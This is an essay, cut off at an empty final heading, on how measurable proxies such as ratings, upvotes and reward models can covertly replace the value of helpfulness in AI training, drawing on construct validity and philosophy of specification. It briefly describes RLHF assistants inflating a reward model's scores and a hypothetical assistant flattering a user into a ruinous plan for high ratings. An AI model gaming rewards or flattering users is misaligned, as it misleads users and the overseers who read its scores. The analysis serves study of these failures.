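# When a measure replaces the value it was meant to express

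## What does it mean to measure a value such as helpfulness?

Developers of AI assistants usually describe what they want in broad words, such as "helpful" and "harmless." Each word names a target value, the broad end that a measure is supposed to express. To train or grade a system on that value, someone has to build a procedure that takes an answer and returns a verdict or a number. Social scientists call this step operationalization. The resulting number is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target value.

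A proxy may serve its target value well, but it may also express a different value. A replacement occurs when a different end determines what counts as success while people keep using the word "helpfulness", which they can do because the chart still carries that label. Making a value more precise is a specification, not a replacement, if the precise version still satisfies the original end. A replacement is covert when the people who hold or oversee the value haven't noticed it. This can happen without anyone deceiving them, since a series of reasonable-looking decisions about wording, staffing and sampling is enough.

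### How a number trains a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and writes by drawing from them. After initially training a model on a very large body of text, developers often adjust it further using rewards. The model produces answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called a reward, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Over many repetitions, the model's answers shift toward whatever scores well. The developer's idea of helpfulness affects this process only through the reward.

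People are too slow to score every answer in such a run, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgments. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic did this. Crowdworkers talked with an assistant, saw two possible responses at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. The researchers trained a reward model on those choices and used its scores as the reward. They mostly let the crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant.

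A judge is a language model that does similar work, usually from written instructions alone. It scores answers, either its own or another model's. The instructions may include a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, such as five points for a correct answer, three for staying within the user's budget and two for clarity. Developers use judges to grade finished systems and to supply rewards, so a flaw in a rubric can affect a model's behaviour as well as its grades.

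### From the concept to the score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted a four-level framework from the social sciences to analyze such procedures. The background concept is the broad, loose set of meanings that people attach to a word. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, with an account of how it connects to things one can observe. The measurement instrument is what produces the scores, such as annotation guidelines, classifiers and rules for combining results. The measurements are the scores themselves. The paper works through the example of text that demeans social groups. Measuring helpfulness involves the same four levels, and each requires a choice that could introduce a value other than helpfulness.

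As a background concept, helping someone can mean finishing their task, teaching them to do it themselves, or telling them that the task rests on a mistake. A student who asks for a finished essay would be treated very differently under each meaning. Choosing among these meanings requires deciding whose understanding of help to consider. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Empty Signifier Problem* that deciding which behaviours matter becomes, in practice, deciding whose preferences matter. If a company listens only to users in the moment of use, it can end up treating satisfaction as help before anyone has written a definition.

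The systematized concept narrows all this to a definition, and published definitions differ. In *DRIFTLENS* (2026), a paper on personalized language models, human raters scored helpfulness from 0 to 4, and the top score required complete, actionable information with useful examples or reasoning. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), a study of reward models, also uses a scale from 0 to 4, but gives its top score to an answer that fits the "spirit" of the prompt. A terse reply that gives an expert exactly what she wanted would get full marks on the second scale but might lose a point on the first for completeness. The guidelines for GopherCite, a DeepMind system that Kirk and colleagues include in their survey, told annotators to favour answers that require less reading. Rewarding thoroughness and rewarding brevity are both defensible, but they would produce different assistants.

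After defining helpfulness, researchers must decide who will rate it and how. *DRIFTLENS* used three annotators and discarded annotations that took less than ten seconds. This filter removes the most careless work, but it keeps judgments made in eleven seconds, which is long enough to tell whether advice looks complete but rarely whether it works. The ratings can therefore reflect the appearance of help even if the definition was sound.

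The Stanford Human Preferences dataset pairs comments from Reddit and counts one as preferred if it was posted later but still scored higher. Its documentation, as Kirk and colleagues note, equates upvotes with helpfulness. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a judge that was instructed to predict which of two answers readers would upvote. The instructions reminded it that people also upvote what is interesting and entertaining. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a comparison of data sources for training, lists visibility, humor and community norms among the things that upvotes reflect. Models trained on this dataset did worse than models trained on comparisons by annotators with explicit guidelines, and restricting the topics did not close the gap. This suggests that the votes themselves are the problem, but Reddit comments also differ in register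 from an assistant's replies, which could also explain the gap.

At the last level, someone has to choose a set of conversations to score. Wallach and colleagues stress that the choice of population and sample is crucial to what the measurements mean. An average over short factual questions in English is poor evidence of how well a model would help a tenant with an eviction notice in Tagalog. Averaging also involves a judgment about whose needs count, because many small gains on common requests can outweigh a serious failure on a rare one.

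According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which rested on a contested definition or on none. Researchers can at least debate a contested definition, but without any definition they have nothing to check the instrument against. Easier measurement adds to the difficulty, because a researcher can now have a language model draft many plausible rubrics for one concept, each with a slightly different boundary. Dell and Rambachan (2026) point out in *The Measurement Revolution?* that choosing among these rubrics means choosing among constructs, not merely among ways of implementing one.

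### Construct validity

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) used the psychological term "construct" for an attribute that researchers postulate and assume is reflected in test performance. They held that researchers must investigate construct validity whenever no available criterion fully defines the quality they want to measure. In one of their examples, a theorist who defines hunger as a tissue's need for food can't equate it with time since feeding, which is easy to record but ignores how much energy the animal has spent.

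Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it claims to capture. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) stress that it is a matter of degree, which no single test can settle. On their account, a good measure draws on all the properties that belong to the construct and no others. A measure can therefore fail in two ways, which got their usual names from Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure leaves out part of the concept, and construct-irrelevant variance means that something outside the concept affects the score. Messick thought that both occur in every assessment.

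In an American health care example that Jacobs and Wallach discuss at length, a single measure has both failures. Risk models select patients for programs that offer extra care, and many of these models use the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Cost leaves out untreated illness and also reflects access to care, which is different from need. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, and when Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such model, only 18% of the patients it selected were Black.

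Measures of helpfulness can fail in the same two ways. Upvotes can reflect humor as well as help, and a rating that someone gives before trying the advice doesn't reflect whether it works. But people can disagree about which qualities are irrelevant to a concept. Messick observes that skill in communicating mathematics could contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge and yet belong in a test of a broader "mathematical power". Similarly, a warm tone is probably part of helping someone in grief, but probably not part of helping someone fix a server. Statistics can't settle this, so someone has to define what helpfulness includes.

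Other doubts do yield to experiment. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, compared what people think will help them with what does. They had 126 people answer 300 multi-step math and trivia questions with the aid of step-by-step plans written by language models. Participants first picked which of two plans they expected to help more. They then received one of the two at random, and the researchers recorded whether their first answer was right and how long it took. A skilled player can succeed with a bad plan, so the researchers estimated skill and difficulty together, using a model from educational testing. In simplified form:

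$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the skill of player $j$, $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of a question when paired with plan $i$, $\gamma_i$ measures how sharply that pairing separates strong players from weak ones, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. If two plans are for the same question, the one with the lower $\beta$ helped more.

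Users' preferences predicted the more helpful plan with an accuracy below 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. Reward models and a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o did no better. This is good evidence against asking people to choose between two answers before using either, a common method, at least for tasks of this kind. It isn't evidence against human ratings in general. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators' choices are reasonable measurements when annotators share an understanding of the concept, their views are stable, and the interface doesn't distort them. Many tasks with clear differences in quality plausibly meet these conditions. Balepur and colleagues' measure of helpfulness is also an operationalization. It rewards quick, correct answers under a three-minute limit, so a plan that taught people more but took them longer would count as less helpful.

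### Where a system's value sits

The claim that an assistant "values helpfulness" can refer to the developer's written statement of what the assistant should do, the training signal (the scores that shaped the model), or the model's learned dispositions (what it tends to do across situations, including ones that never came up in training). A replacement can occur between any two of these.

The work of Bai and colleagues shows how a training signal can differ from the stated aim. The researchers wanted an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. To collect data on harmlessness, they had crowdworkers provoke the assistant and pick the *more harmful* of two responses. The resulting comparisons covered bad conduct thoroughly and good conduct much less, which the researchers themselves thought was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

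The reward signal and the model's dispositions can also differ, because training on a reward does not copy the scoring rule into the model. If the correct answers in training also happened to be long, the model may have learned to give correct answers or to give long ones, and the reward log would look the same in either case until a prompt needed a short answer. A developer can easily make the written statement differ from the dispositions too, by rewriting the statement without retraining the model.

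Bai and colleagues also tested for such a gap by splitting their comparison data in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained assistants against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two sets of scores stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores on average. The assistants had learned habits that raised their scores on that model more than on the other, a small Goodhart effect (pursuing a proxy weakens its link to the target value). Close agreement would not have proved the assistants helpful either, because both reward models learned from the same pool of crowdworkers and would share any mistake those workers made consistently.

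### Evidence, temporary aim, end

The importance of a gap between a proxy and the value it stands for depends on how people use the measure. Cronbach and Meehl describe an employer who gives applicants a test with blocks. The employer doesn't care about blocks, but uses the score as evidence about something else. In a work sample, however, the behaviour being tested may be an end in itself. If the job is typing, a typing test directly measures most of what the employer wants.

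A measure can also serve as a temporary aim. A team might train toward a reward model's score for one run, keep other checks, and plan to drop the score once it stops tracking what users need. In Cronbach and Meehl's history of temperature, people first judged heat by touch and came to trust the mercury thermometer partly because it agreed with them. Later they rightly trusted the thermometer over touch, so replacing the original criterion is not always a loss. But they had strong reasons to do so, because observers agreed on the thermometer's readings, it made melting points come out regular, and kinetic theory eventually explained why mercury expands with heat. Reward models have no comparable theory behind them, so when a score conflicts with how users actually fared, there is little reason yet to trust the score over the outcome.

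All these uses look alike from outside as long as the proxy and the target value agree. The differences become visible in a divergence case, where the two recommend different actions. Balepur and colleagues found 129 cases in which users preferred the plan that helped them less. A team that treats preference as evidence would weigh it against the results and change its mind about the plan. A team that uses preference as a temporary aim would take such cases as a reason to look for a better one. A team for which preference has become the end would see nothing to fix, because by its standard the preferred plan is the more helpful one.

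## When does making a value precise refine it, and when does it replace it?

A team that judges its success by user preference can claim that it has worked out what helpfulness consists in, rather than given up on it. Such claims are sometimes true, because any usable standard has to add content to "be helpful", and adding content doesn't by itself change the end. The most developed test of such claims comes from a debate in moral philosophy about whether people can reason about their ends at all.

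### Working out what an end consists in

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people deliberate about what contributes to their ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, in his example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. On a familiar reading, this limits reasoning to finding means. David Wiggins argued in the 1970s that Aristotle's Greek phrase covers not only means but also the constituents of an end, the things that achieving it would consist in. Someone who wants an interesting holiday has to decide what would count as one before she can usefully compare fares. Aurel Kolnai opposed Aristotle's wording more directly in a 1962 paper, *Deliberation is of Ends*. He thought that choosing among means already involves weighing ends, since each means affects other things the person cares about.

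According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, people want to have successful careers or be loyal friends without being clear about what that demands of them. Until they make the end more precise, they can't choose means to it or rank outcomes by it. The entry concedes that this kind of reflection has no straightforward criteria for success, which encourages a view, common in the social sciences and associated with David Hume, that nobody reasons about final ends at all. If that view is right, a company that equates helping people with pleasing them has picked a different end rather than made a mistake about helping.

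Wiggins's distinction helps somewhat with this problem. Suppose an assistant helps a tenant with an eviction notice. Explaining the notice in words she understands is part of helping her, and a fast server is a means to helping her. Her five-star rating afterwards is a sign of help rather than a part of it or a means to it, and things other than help could also produce that rating.

### Richardson's conditions

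The philosopher Henry Richardson tried to supply the missing criteria in a 1990 article and later in a book. In *Specifying ends*, a chapter of the book, Richardson (1994) defines specification as a relation between two ends or two norms, which differs from deducing an action from a rule or finding means to an end. He thinks specification is possible because the norms people start from are not absolute. "Keep your promises" normally means that one should *generally* keep them, which leaves open when, how and to whom.

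Bioethicists adopted the account and restated it many times. Nordgren (2023), in *Pandemics and the precautionary principle*, and Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, who rejects the account, between them give these conditions for a norm $p$ to specify a norm $q$:

1. Both norms are of the same type, so that a requirement specifies a requirement and a permission specifies a permission.
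2. Every act that satisfies the "absolute counterpart" of $p$ also satisfies the absolute counterpart of $q$. The absolute counterpart of a norm is the same norm without exceptions ("for all actions" in place of "for most actions").
3. $p$ adds substantive clauses to $q$, about what, where, when, why, how, by whom or to whom. Rearranging the logical form or creating an exception is not enough.
4. The added clauses are relevant to $q$.

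If $S(x)$ is the set of acts that satisfy a norm, and a star marks the absolute counterpart, the condition about acts is

$$S(p^*) \subseteq S(q^*)$$

We can call this the inclusion test. It uses the versions of the norms that allow no exceptions because a norm that holds "generally" allows some violations, so no single act could show that someone had failed to follow it.

The other conditions matter too. Consider the instruction "Give true answers the user can act on, and mention one of our products in each." Every answer that satisfies it is true and usable, so the instruction passes the inclusion test. But mentioning a product has nothing to do with helping, so the instruction fails the relevance condition. Without that condition, a company could add any aim it liked to helpfulness and call the result a refinement.

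Adding an exception to a value can limit it without making it more precise. An assistant that refuses a dangerous request complies with "be helpful unless the request is dangerous" without helping the person who asked, so the rule fails the inclusion test as a refinement of "be helpful." The "unless" clause states a limit that another value, harmlessness, places on helping. A developer may have excellent reasons for that limit, but they concern harmlessness, so it would be a mistake to record the change as an improved understanding of help.

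Many different specifications of one norm can meet all four conditions. Richardson appeals to coherence to choose among them. In his Harvard dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), he proposes that we specify an end in the way that makes all our ends fit together best, and that trained perception of the situation helps us notice which ends are relevant. For example, "show the user how to solve the problem" and "give the user the finished solution" are both plausible specifications of "be helpful." A tutoring company that also wants its students to learn has a reason to choose the first, while a tax-filing service probably should choose the second.

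### Two candidates for "be helpful"

The candidate "give true answers the user can act on" is a requirement, like the original. It adds that the answers must be true and that the user must be able to act on them, and both additions plainly bear on helping. The inclusion test is harder to pass. A true, usable answer about trains to Boston doesn't help someone who asked about Austin, so the wording has to mean answers to the question the user asked. Even then, an answer may not help, as when a student asks for a solution but would be better off with a hint. The candidate can still pass with a sensible reading and perhaps another clause or two, and each repair comes from asking what would help the user.

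"Get high ratings" fails the same test. An assistant can get a high rating by flattering a user about a business plan that will ruin him. The flattery satisfies the precise norm but doesn't help him. Balepur and colleagues' divergence cases showed that this kind of failure also occurs outside thought experiments.

Bioethics has a close parallel. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook made specification popular in medicine, offered "follow a patient's advance directive whenever it is clear and relevant" as a specification of respect for autonomy. An advance directive is a document stating what treatment a person wants if they later can't decide. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006), a critique of specification, explains why Richardson objected. A patient may change her mind while still competent but never update the document. A doctor who then follows it satisfies the rule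 but overrides the patient. Richardson called the link between directives and autonomy "a theoretical achievement", meaning that establishing it takes a fairly complex argument.

Likewise, someone may be able to show that high ratings go with real help for some users and tasks. That would make ratings good evidence of help, but not what help consists in. One could also revise the norm to "get high ratings from people who have tried the advice and are rating only whether it worked." This is much better, but it relies on the phrase "whether it worked", which brings the original end back in.

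A norm can pass the inclusion test and still be a bad standard. "Correct the user's spelling mistakes" arguably passes, since correcting a mistake generally helps a little, but an assistant trained on nothing else would be useless to the tenant. In Messick's terms, the test detects construct-irrelevant variance but not construct underrepresentation. According to *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation*, Richardson allows a specified norm either to stand alongside the original or to replace it. The choice matters for measurement because if "be helpful" remains in force beside the spelling rule, someone can still object that the assistant is no use with eviction notices. If only the spelling rule remains, it has replaced the original value with a narrower standard of success, even though every act that satisfies the rule helps someone.

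### Explication and changing the subject

Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of science, defended a much freer way of making concepts precise. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he described "explication", in which a theorist replaces a vague everyday concept with an exact one. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (useful for stating general laws, for instance) and as simple as the other requirements allow. Similarity is only one of these requirements, and Carnap accepted considerable departures from the old concept. For example, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench beside it, but a thermometer may give the same reading for both. "Has a lower temperature" therefore doesn't specify "feels colder" by Richardson's inclusion test, but Carnap would not have objected to the difference.

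P. F. Strawson objected in a 1963 essay that replacing an everyday concept with an exact one changes the subject. A philosopher puzzled by the everyday concept wants to understand it, and the substitute doesn't give him that understanding. Strawson compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap answered that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs, but that a particular job may need a special tool.

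Both seem right, but about different requests. A developer who needs a signal for one training run may be well served by an exact proxy, even if it departs from ordinary helpfulness. A regulator who asks whether the assistant helps people wants to know about helpfulness as ordinarily understood, so answering with a chart of ratings would change the subject in Strawson's sense.

Using Carnap to defend a proxy for helpfulness raises a further difficulty. Whether a new concept is fruitful depends on its purpose. Temperature was fruitful because it made physical laws simpler. A proxy for helpfulness is supposed to produce assistants that help people, so a developer has to keep the old, vague concept of help to judge whether the exact one is fruitful.

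### Ends with no settled boundary

The inclusion test assumes that we can say which acts satisfy the original norm. We often can't when the end is vague. For example, people disagree about whether writing a student's essay helps her, and more information about the essay might not settle the disagreement. If "helpful" has no settled boundary, there may be no fact about whether everything that satisfies "complete the task as requested" is helpful.

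The test can show that a precise definition replaces a value without settling every disputed case, because one clear counterexample is enough. Flattering someone into bankruptcy clearly isn't help, even if they rate it highly, so "get high ratings" fails as a definition of help wherever the line falls for essays. Showing that a definition refines the value is harder, because there must be no counterexamples, even among the disputed cases.

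Richardson's later work suggests how to settle the disputed cases. *Moral powers and the moral community* (Cruft, 2023) describes Richardson's view that a moral community can settle what was previously indeterminate by creating new norms. Two people first work out together how to respect a right that one of them holds and whose content is unclear. Others come to accept their solution, and eventually the whole community ratifies it. On this view, students, teachers and developers could settle whether essay-writing counts as help, even if the question had no answer before. A developer who settles it alone, in a guideline for annotators, has completed at most the first step, and usually without the student.

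Furlan thinks Richardson contradicts himself by claiming that a specification both respects the original norm and changes that norm's content. Other writers on the method also disagree about whether specification produces a new norm. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* says it does, while Nordgren insists it does not.

The two claims are compatible when a clause only narrows what the original left open. "Give true answers the user can act on" forbids some replies that "be helpful" didn't clearly forbid, so the content has changed, but anyone who follows the new norm still follows the old one. Furlan's complaint holds when a clause releases someone from something the original required. An act can then satisfy the new norm while violating the old one, and it is hard to see how the new norm respects the old one.

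### Values that no rule captures

Another objection is that values such as kindness are uncodifiable, meaning that no finite set of rules, stated without moral vocabulary, picks out exactly the right acts. Furlan defends this thesis, drawing on John McDowell, who argued that however carefully someone writes down what virtue requires, cases will turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong." This can happen without the person changing her mind, because her understanding never had the form of a rule. Furlan points to Plato's Euthyphro, who could use the word "piety" but whose definitions of it always let in too much or too little.

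Furlan gives a reason to expect this. A consideration that counts in favour of an act in one situation can count against it in another, depending on the other facts, and the possible combinations may be infinite. Specifying a principle for all of them would require a list of conditions many pages long, which he compares to the US tax code, which he puts at 70,000 pages. Whenever two specifications conflict, someone must write another to resolve the conflict.

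Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied that if right acts had no factual pattern in common, people couldn't use the word "right" rationally or apply it to new cases. Furlan answers that a pattern need not amount to a definition. For example, nearly all crows are black, but nothing about the crows seen so far guarantees the colour of the next one.

This answer gives defenders of specification most of what they need. If reliable patterns exist, a more precise norm can be an improvement even if it isn't final. Richardson doesn't promise a final code, since his specifications remain open to revision. Beauchamp denies that the need for judgment is an imperfection in principles. In a passage that *Compassionate Principlism* quotes, he and Childress say that no general moral theory has ever produced a fully specified system of norms for health care ethics. The uncodifiability thesis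 challenges the hope of completing such a system, which few defenders of specification hold.

The objection has more force against automated scoring than against bioethics. A doctor who sees that a rule gives the wrong result can set it aside, but an automated judge with a fixed rubric applies it to every answer, even where a sensible person would ignore it. A reward model trained on examples doesn't depend on a written code in the same way, and might in principle learn a pattern nobody can state. But it might equally learn a different pattern that fits the same examples.

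### Coherence and arbitrary choices

Beauchamp and Childress themselves warn that a specification "may be arbitrary, lack impartiality, or fail for other reasons." Richardson illustrated his method with a case that shows why, which van der Wilt, Grutters and colleagues (2018) retell in *Combining value of information analysis and ethical argumentation in decisions on participation*. The parents of a severely malformed newborn want doctors to withhold nutrition and hydration so that the child can die. Three norms seem to conflict: it is generally wrong to kill innocent persons, one should generally respect parents' reasonable choices, and professionals should generally act in the best interest of those in their care.

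The deliberators might conclude that self-consciousness is what deserves respect in persons, and restrict the norm against killing to beings who have it or could develop it. If this newborn will never develop it, the norm no longer forbids what the parents want. If the newborn might become self-conscious, the deliberators might instead restrict the norm about parents to choices that respect the child's rights. The method can therefore support either outcome, depending on the facts and on which clauses people add.

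*Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* objects that Richardson gives almost no reasoning for choosing self-consciousness, and that the finished rule hides the considerations that were in conflict. The inclusion test also raises a problem, because letting a newborn without that potential die complies with the restricted norm but violates the original if it counts as killing an innocent person. Van der Wilt and colleagues describe a way around this, which is to treat the norm against killing as itself a specification of respect for persons and ask what respect requires here. The answer then depends on whether respect for persons extends to this newborn, and the people involved are likely to disagree about that.

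Coherence doesn't obviously settle such disagreements, partly because philosophers don't agree on what it is. *The principle of respect for autonomy*, an interview study with oncology physicians and molecular biologists, cites one account on which coherence includes consistency, explanatory relations between beliefs, generality and simplicity. A metric could do very well on this account. "The better answer is the one users rate higher" is simple, general and consistent, and it explains many judgments. It also fits a company's other goals, such as growth. A team that chose its definition of helpfulness purely for coherence might well choose ratings.

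Richardson's best reply is that coherence only ranks candidates that have already met the other conditions. Ratings fail the inclusion test, so their fit with the company's other ends doesn't matter. This reply works against crude proxies, but it doesn't help when two candidates both pass and one happens to suit the company better. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues that specification necessarily appeals to human goods and evils and therefore needs a theory of the good. For an assistant, that would mean an account of what help is good for, such as getting a task done, understanding it, or depending less on the assistant next time.

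In *Specifying Specification*, Paulo (2016) suggests that specification, when spelled out in enough detail, looks very similar to deduction as legal theorists use the term. If so, a developer could set out the step from "be helpful" to a rubric item as an argument with explicit premises. A critic could then reject a particular premise, such as "longer answers are more complete", instead of just feeling that the rubric is off. This wouldn't guarantee good premises, but it would make arbitrary ones easier to find.

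### How finely to describe the end

Whether an end has changed also depends on how much detail we use to describe it. Suppose a developer's assistant at first gives people answers they can act on, and two years later gives them answers they enjoy. At both times the developer can say that the assistant "aims to help." That description may stay true, or at least be hard to show false, while every more detailed description of what the assistant does becomes false.

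Equality is a value broad enough to have rival definitions. *On value compatibility*, a paper on distributing health care in a pandemic, lists some of them, including equal spending per person, equal access for equal need, and equal health. Two agencies could both sincerely endorse equality and still send the same vaccines to different people. An agency could also switch from equal spending to equal health without having to change its mission statement.

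At the other extreme, if the end is described in enough detail, every change counts as a replacement. If the end is "satisfy this rubric, word for word", then fixing an ambiguous sentence in the rubric produces a new end. A good test should count some edits as replacements and others as refinements.

A reasonable choice is to compare the old and new ends at the broadest level of description that still excludes the acts that people who hold the value want excluded. Richardson holds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) explains, that the end someone acts for indicates in part what she will *not* do. "Aims to help" rules out very little until someone adds, for example, that the assistant won't tell users their plans are sound when they aren't. At that level, moving from usable answers to enjoyable ones counts as a change, because the old end excluded pleasant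 falsehoods and the new one doesn't. Rewording the rubric for clarity doesn't count as a change, because the rubric still excludes the same acts.

This turns a dispute about the word "help" into a dispute about particular acts, which is easier to have. But the choice of level still isn't objective. People who hold the value may disagree about which acts it excludes, and a developer can pick a level that makes its own change look small.

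### Revising an end in the open

Some replacements are improvements. A developer might decide that its assistant should teach students instead of doing their homework. If the original goal was "complete the task as requested", this replaces it, since giving a student a hint doesn't complete the task. That is fine if the developer has good reasons and the people affected can respond to them. Whether a change preserves the original goal is a separate question from whether it is made openly.

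To revise an end openly, the developer has to state the old and new ends, give cases where they lead to different actions, and explain why the new action is better. Richardson's requirement that specifications remain open to further deliberation depends on this, because people can't reconsider a decision they don't know anyone has made. Pinkard's seminar report, *Henry Richardson's Presentation to the Moral Innovation Seminar* (2015), describes Richardson's question as how people might reduce moral indeterminacy in a "legitimate and authoritative way." A developer who privately chooses annotation guidelines also reduces indeterminacy, but that choice is not obviously legitimate or authoritative.

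Nordgren's example of the Swedish Corona Commission shows how a change can go unnoticed even in a public document. The commission criticised Sweden's early response to COVID-19 and recommended that the country adopt "the precautionary principle", under which decision-makers should act against a threat without waiting for better data. It favoured temporary closures and a temporary entry ban but wasn't convinced that extended or recurring lockdowns were necessary, although many other countries had introduced lockdowns for precautionary reasons. Nordgren thinks one could probably reconstruct the commission's proposals as a specification of its principle, but the commission didn't present them that way. Readers can see the principle and the measures but not the added clauses that connect them, so they can't easily tell which clauses they would reject.

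Developers can leave the same gap with much smaller edits. Suppose a team changes the top score in its annotation guidelines from "the user could carry out the task after reading this" to "the user would be satisfied with this." The published statement still promises helpfulness. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this pattern application capture, in which a metric comes to determine how people apply a value while the value's stated wording stays the same. The team may have recorded the edit in a changelog and discussed it at a meeting, making it open to the engineers. It remains covert for users and the company's board if they see only the word "helpfulness" and a rising score.

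## How can a replacement go unnoticed?

The team that rewrote its top score could answer every question about its values honestly and still be wrong about what it rewards. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how this happens. One of Nguyen's relatives had planned a long European vacation with two old friends, who turned out to be devoted to their Fitbits (wristbands that count steps). They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously ranked walking above art or friendship; walking was just the only one of the three with a clear score.

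### What counts as value capture

Nguyen says that value capture happens when three conditions hold:

1. An agent has values that are rich, subtle or only half-formed, or is still developing them.
2. The agent is in a setting, often an institution, that presents an explicit version of some value, typically a simplified, standardized or quantified one.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate the agent's practical reasoning in the relevant area.

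Value capture can happen to a group, such as a philosophy department that starts to base its decisions on its university's student evaluation scores. It can also happen with the person's consent. Someone who buys a Fitbit because she hopes tracking her steps will get her to walk has still undergone value capture if the step count replaces the value she started with. But learning a value from someone else isn't value capture if the learner then adapts it. For example, a friend taught Nguyen how to listen to jazz, and over the years Nguyen worked out for himself what moved him in it.

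Value capture overlaps with replacement, but either can occur without the other. Nguyen's account of value capture includes people who adopted a metric as a shortcut before they had settled values, so they had no earlier end to replace. A company that invents its own satisfaction score and keeps refining it can let the score replace helpfulness as its goal without adopting anyone else's metric.

Nguyen has a separate term, value swamping, for cases where people help set the shared standard that later dominates their reasoning. He gives a slightly fictionalized example from a campaign to defend the humanities at his university. The faculty settled on two targets, 5 percent more positions and a 20 percent increase in the representation of people of color. Nguyen also wanted creative work and a diversity of intellectual interests, but a changing set of representatives couldn't have tracked those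 over several years, so they never became targets. A developer's staff could leave parts of helpfulness out of their own rubric in the same way, even if they all cared about those parts.

### Why application capture is the covert kind

In what Nguyen calls wholesale capture, the whole value changes, and so does the way the person describes it. Someone who chose a career for joy and now cares only about money will talk about money, and friends can notice the change.

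In application capture, the person's description of the value stays the same. Nguyen imagines an academic who would say at any point in his career that he cares about truth, wisdom and understanding. But over time he comes to judge each article by its citations and the journal's rank, and then writes more articles like the ones that did well. He isn't lying about his values. He would normally notice the drift by asking himself how his work was going, but he now answers that question with citation counts. He would count a heavily cited article as a success for understanding even if it taught nobody anything.

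A company can make the same mistake in a quarterly review. If the managers ask whether the assistant has become more helpful and look at scores from the new guidelines, they will sincerely report progress. Interviewing them about their values wouldn't reveal the problem. An outsider would have to compare the scores of particular answers with what happened to the users.

Nguyen contrasts this with using a proxy under "full reflective control." Suppose he wants to feel good in his body and less clumsy after too much time at a laptop. That is hard to act on from day to day, so he aims at a step count instead. Unlike someone whose values the Fitbit has captured, he asks after a few months whether he is happier and his body is working better, and he keeps, changes or drops the target accordingly.

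The review has to rest on something other than the metric. A walker can't tell whether the Fitbit is good for her by checking whether her step count has risen. Nguyen doesn't say how often or how thoroughly someone must reflect to stay in control, so some cases will be unclear, such as a team that reads a handful of conversations once a year. He also says that many cases of capture seem to start as innocent uses of a proxy. People have told him that they put on a Fitbit for their health or happiness and found years later that they had forgotten that goal. This is only his observation, but it suggests that a team's original intentions are poor evidence of how it uses a metric now.

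### Law schools and the Human Development Index

Nguyen relies on social scientists who have studied rankings for evidence that value capture occurs. His favourite study is *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), in which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder examined the law school rankings published by *US News and World Report*. As Nguyen retells it, law schools once had different missions. Some trained academic researchers, some prepared students for corporate work, and others served poor communities nearby. Students had to learn about the schools by reading, talking to people and visiting, which often made them think about what they wanted from a legal education.

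Once the rankings appeared, schools that kept an unusual mission usually fell in them, and donations and student interest then dropped sharply. Most schools shifted their focus to the ranking formula, which gave the most weight to incoming students' grades and test scores and graduates' employment rate.

In this part of the story, the administrators' incentives changed. A dean who will lose donors if she admits more local students with low test scores has a reason to turn them away, whatever she thinks of the ranking. Nguyen agrees that the administrators' own values may have stayed the same.

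Nguyen thinks the students are different. Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions among prospective students and found that the rankings came to dominate most students' choices. Some students were responding to employers, who also look at rank, but most seemed to care about rank directly. Nguyen calls this a clear example of value capture.

Whether rank replaced the students' values is less clear than he suggests, because a student who wants a good job and a student who wants rank for its own sake will write similar posts and apply to similar schools. We could tell them apart if the two goals favored different schools. Suppose an applicant wants to defend tenants in her home city, and a lower-ranked school there places more graduates in that work and offers her a scholarship. If she chooses the higher-ranked school anyway and can't say what it would do for her, rank has probably become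 a goal in itself for her. Also, the students who applied before and after the rankings appeared were mostly different people, so the discussions may show that later students formed their values around rank, rather than that rank replaced values they already had.

The other case comes from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's book *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016) and concerns the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. According to Nguyen's account of Merry, the committee behind the index published it with a long report that called the ranking a gross oversimplification. Readers largely ignored the report, and governments around the world came to care a great deal about their rank, even though no concrete rewards depended on it.

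Without such rewards, the governments' behaviour is harder to explain by incentives, so it is better evidence of changed values than the law schools' behaviour. It still isn't decisive, because a minister who privately thinks the index is crude might want a higher rank to avoid embarrassment at home. But the case shows that publishing careful caveats beside a number may do little to change how people use it.

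### Experiments on surrogation

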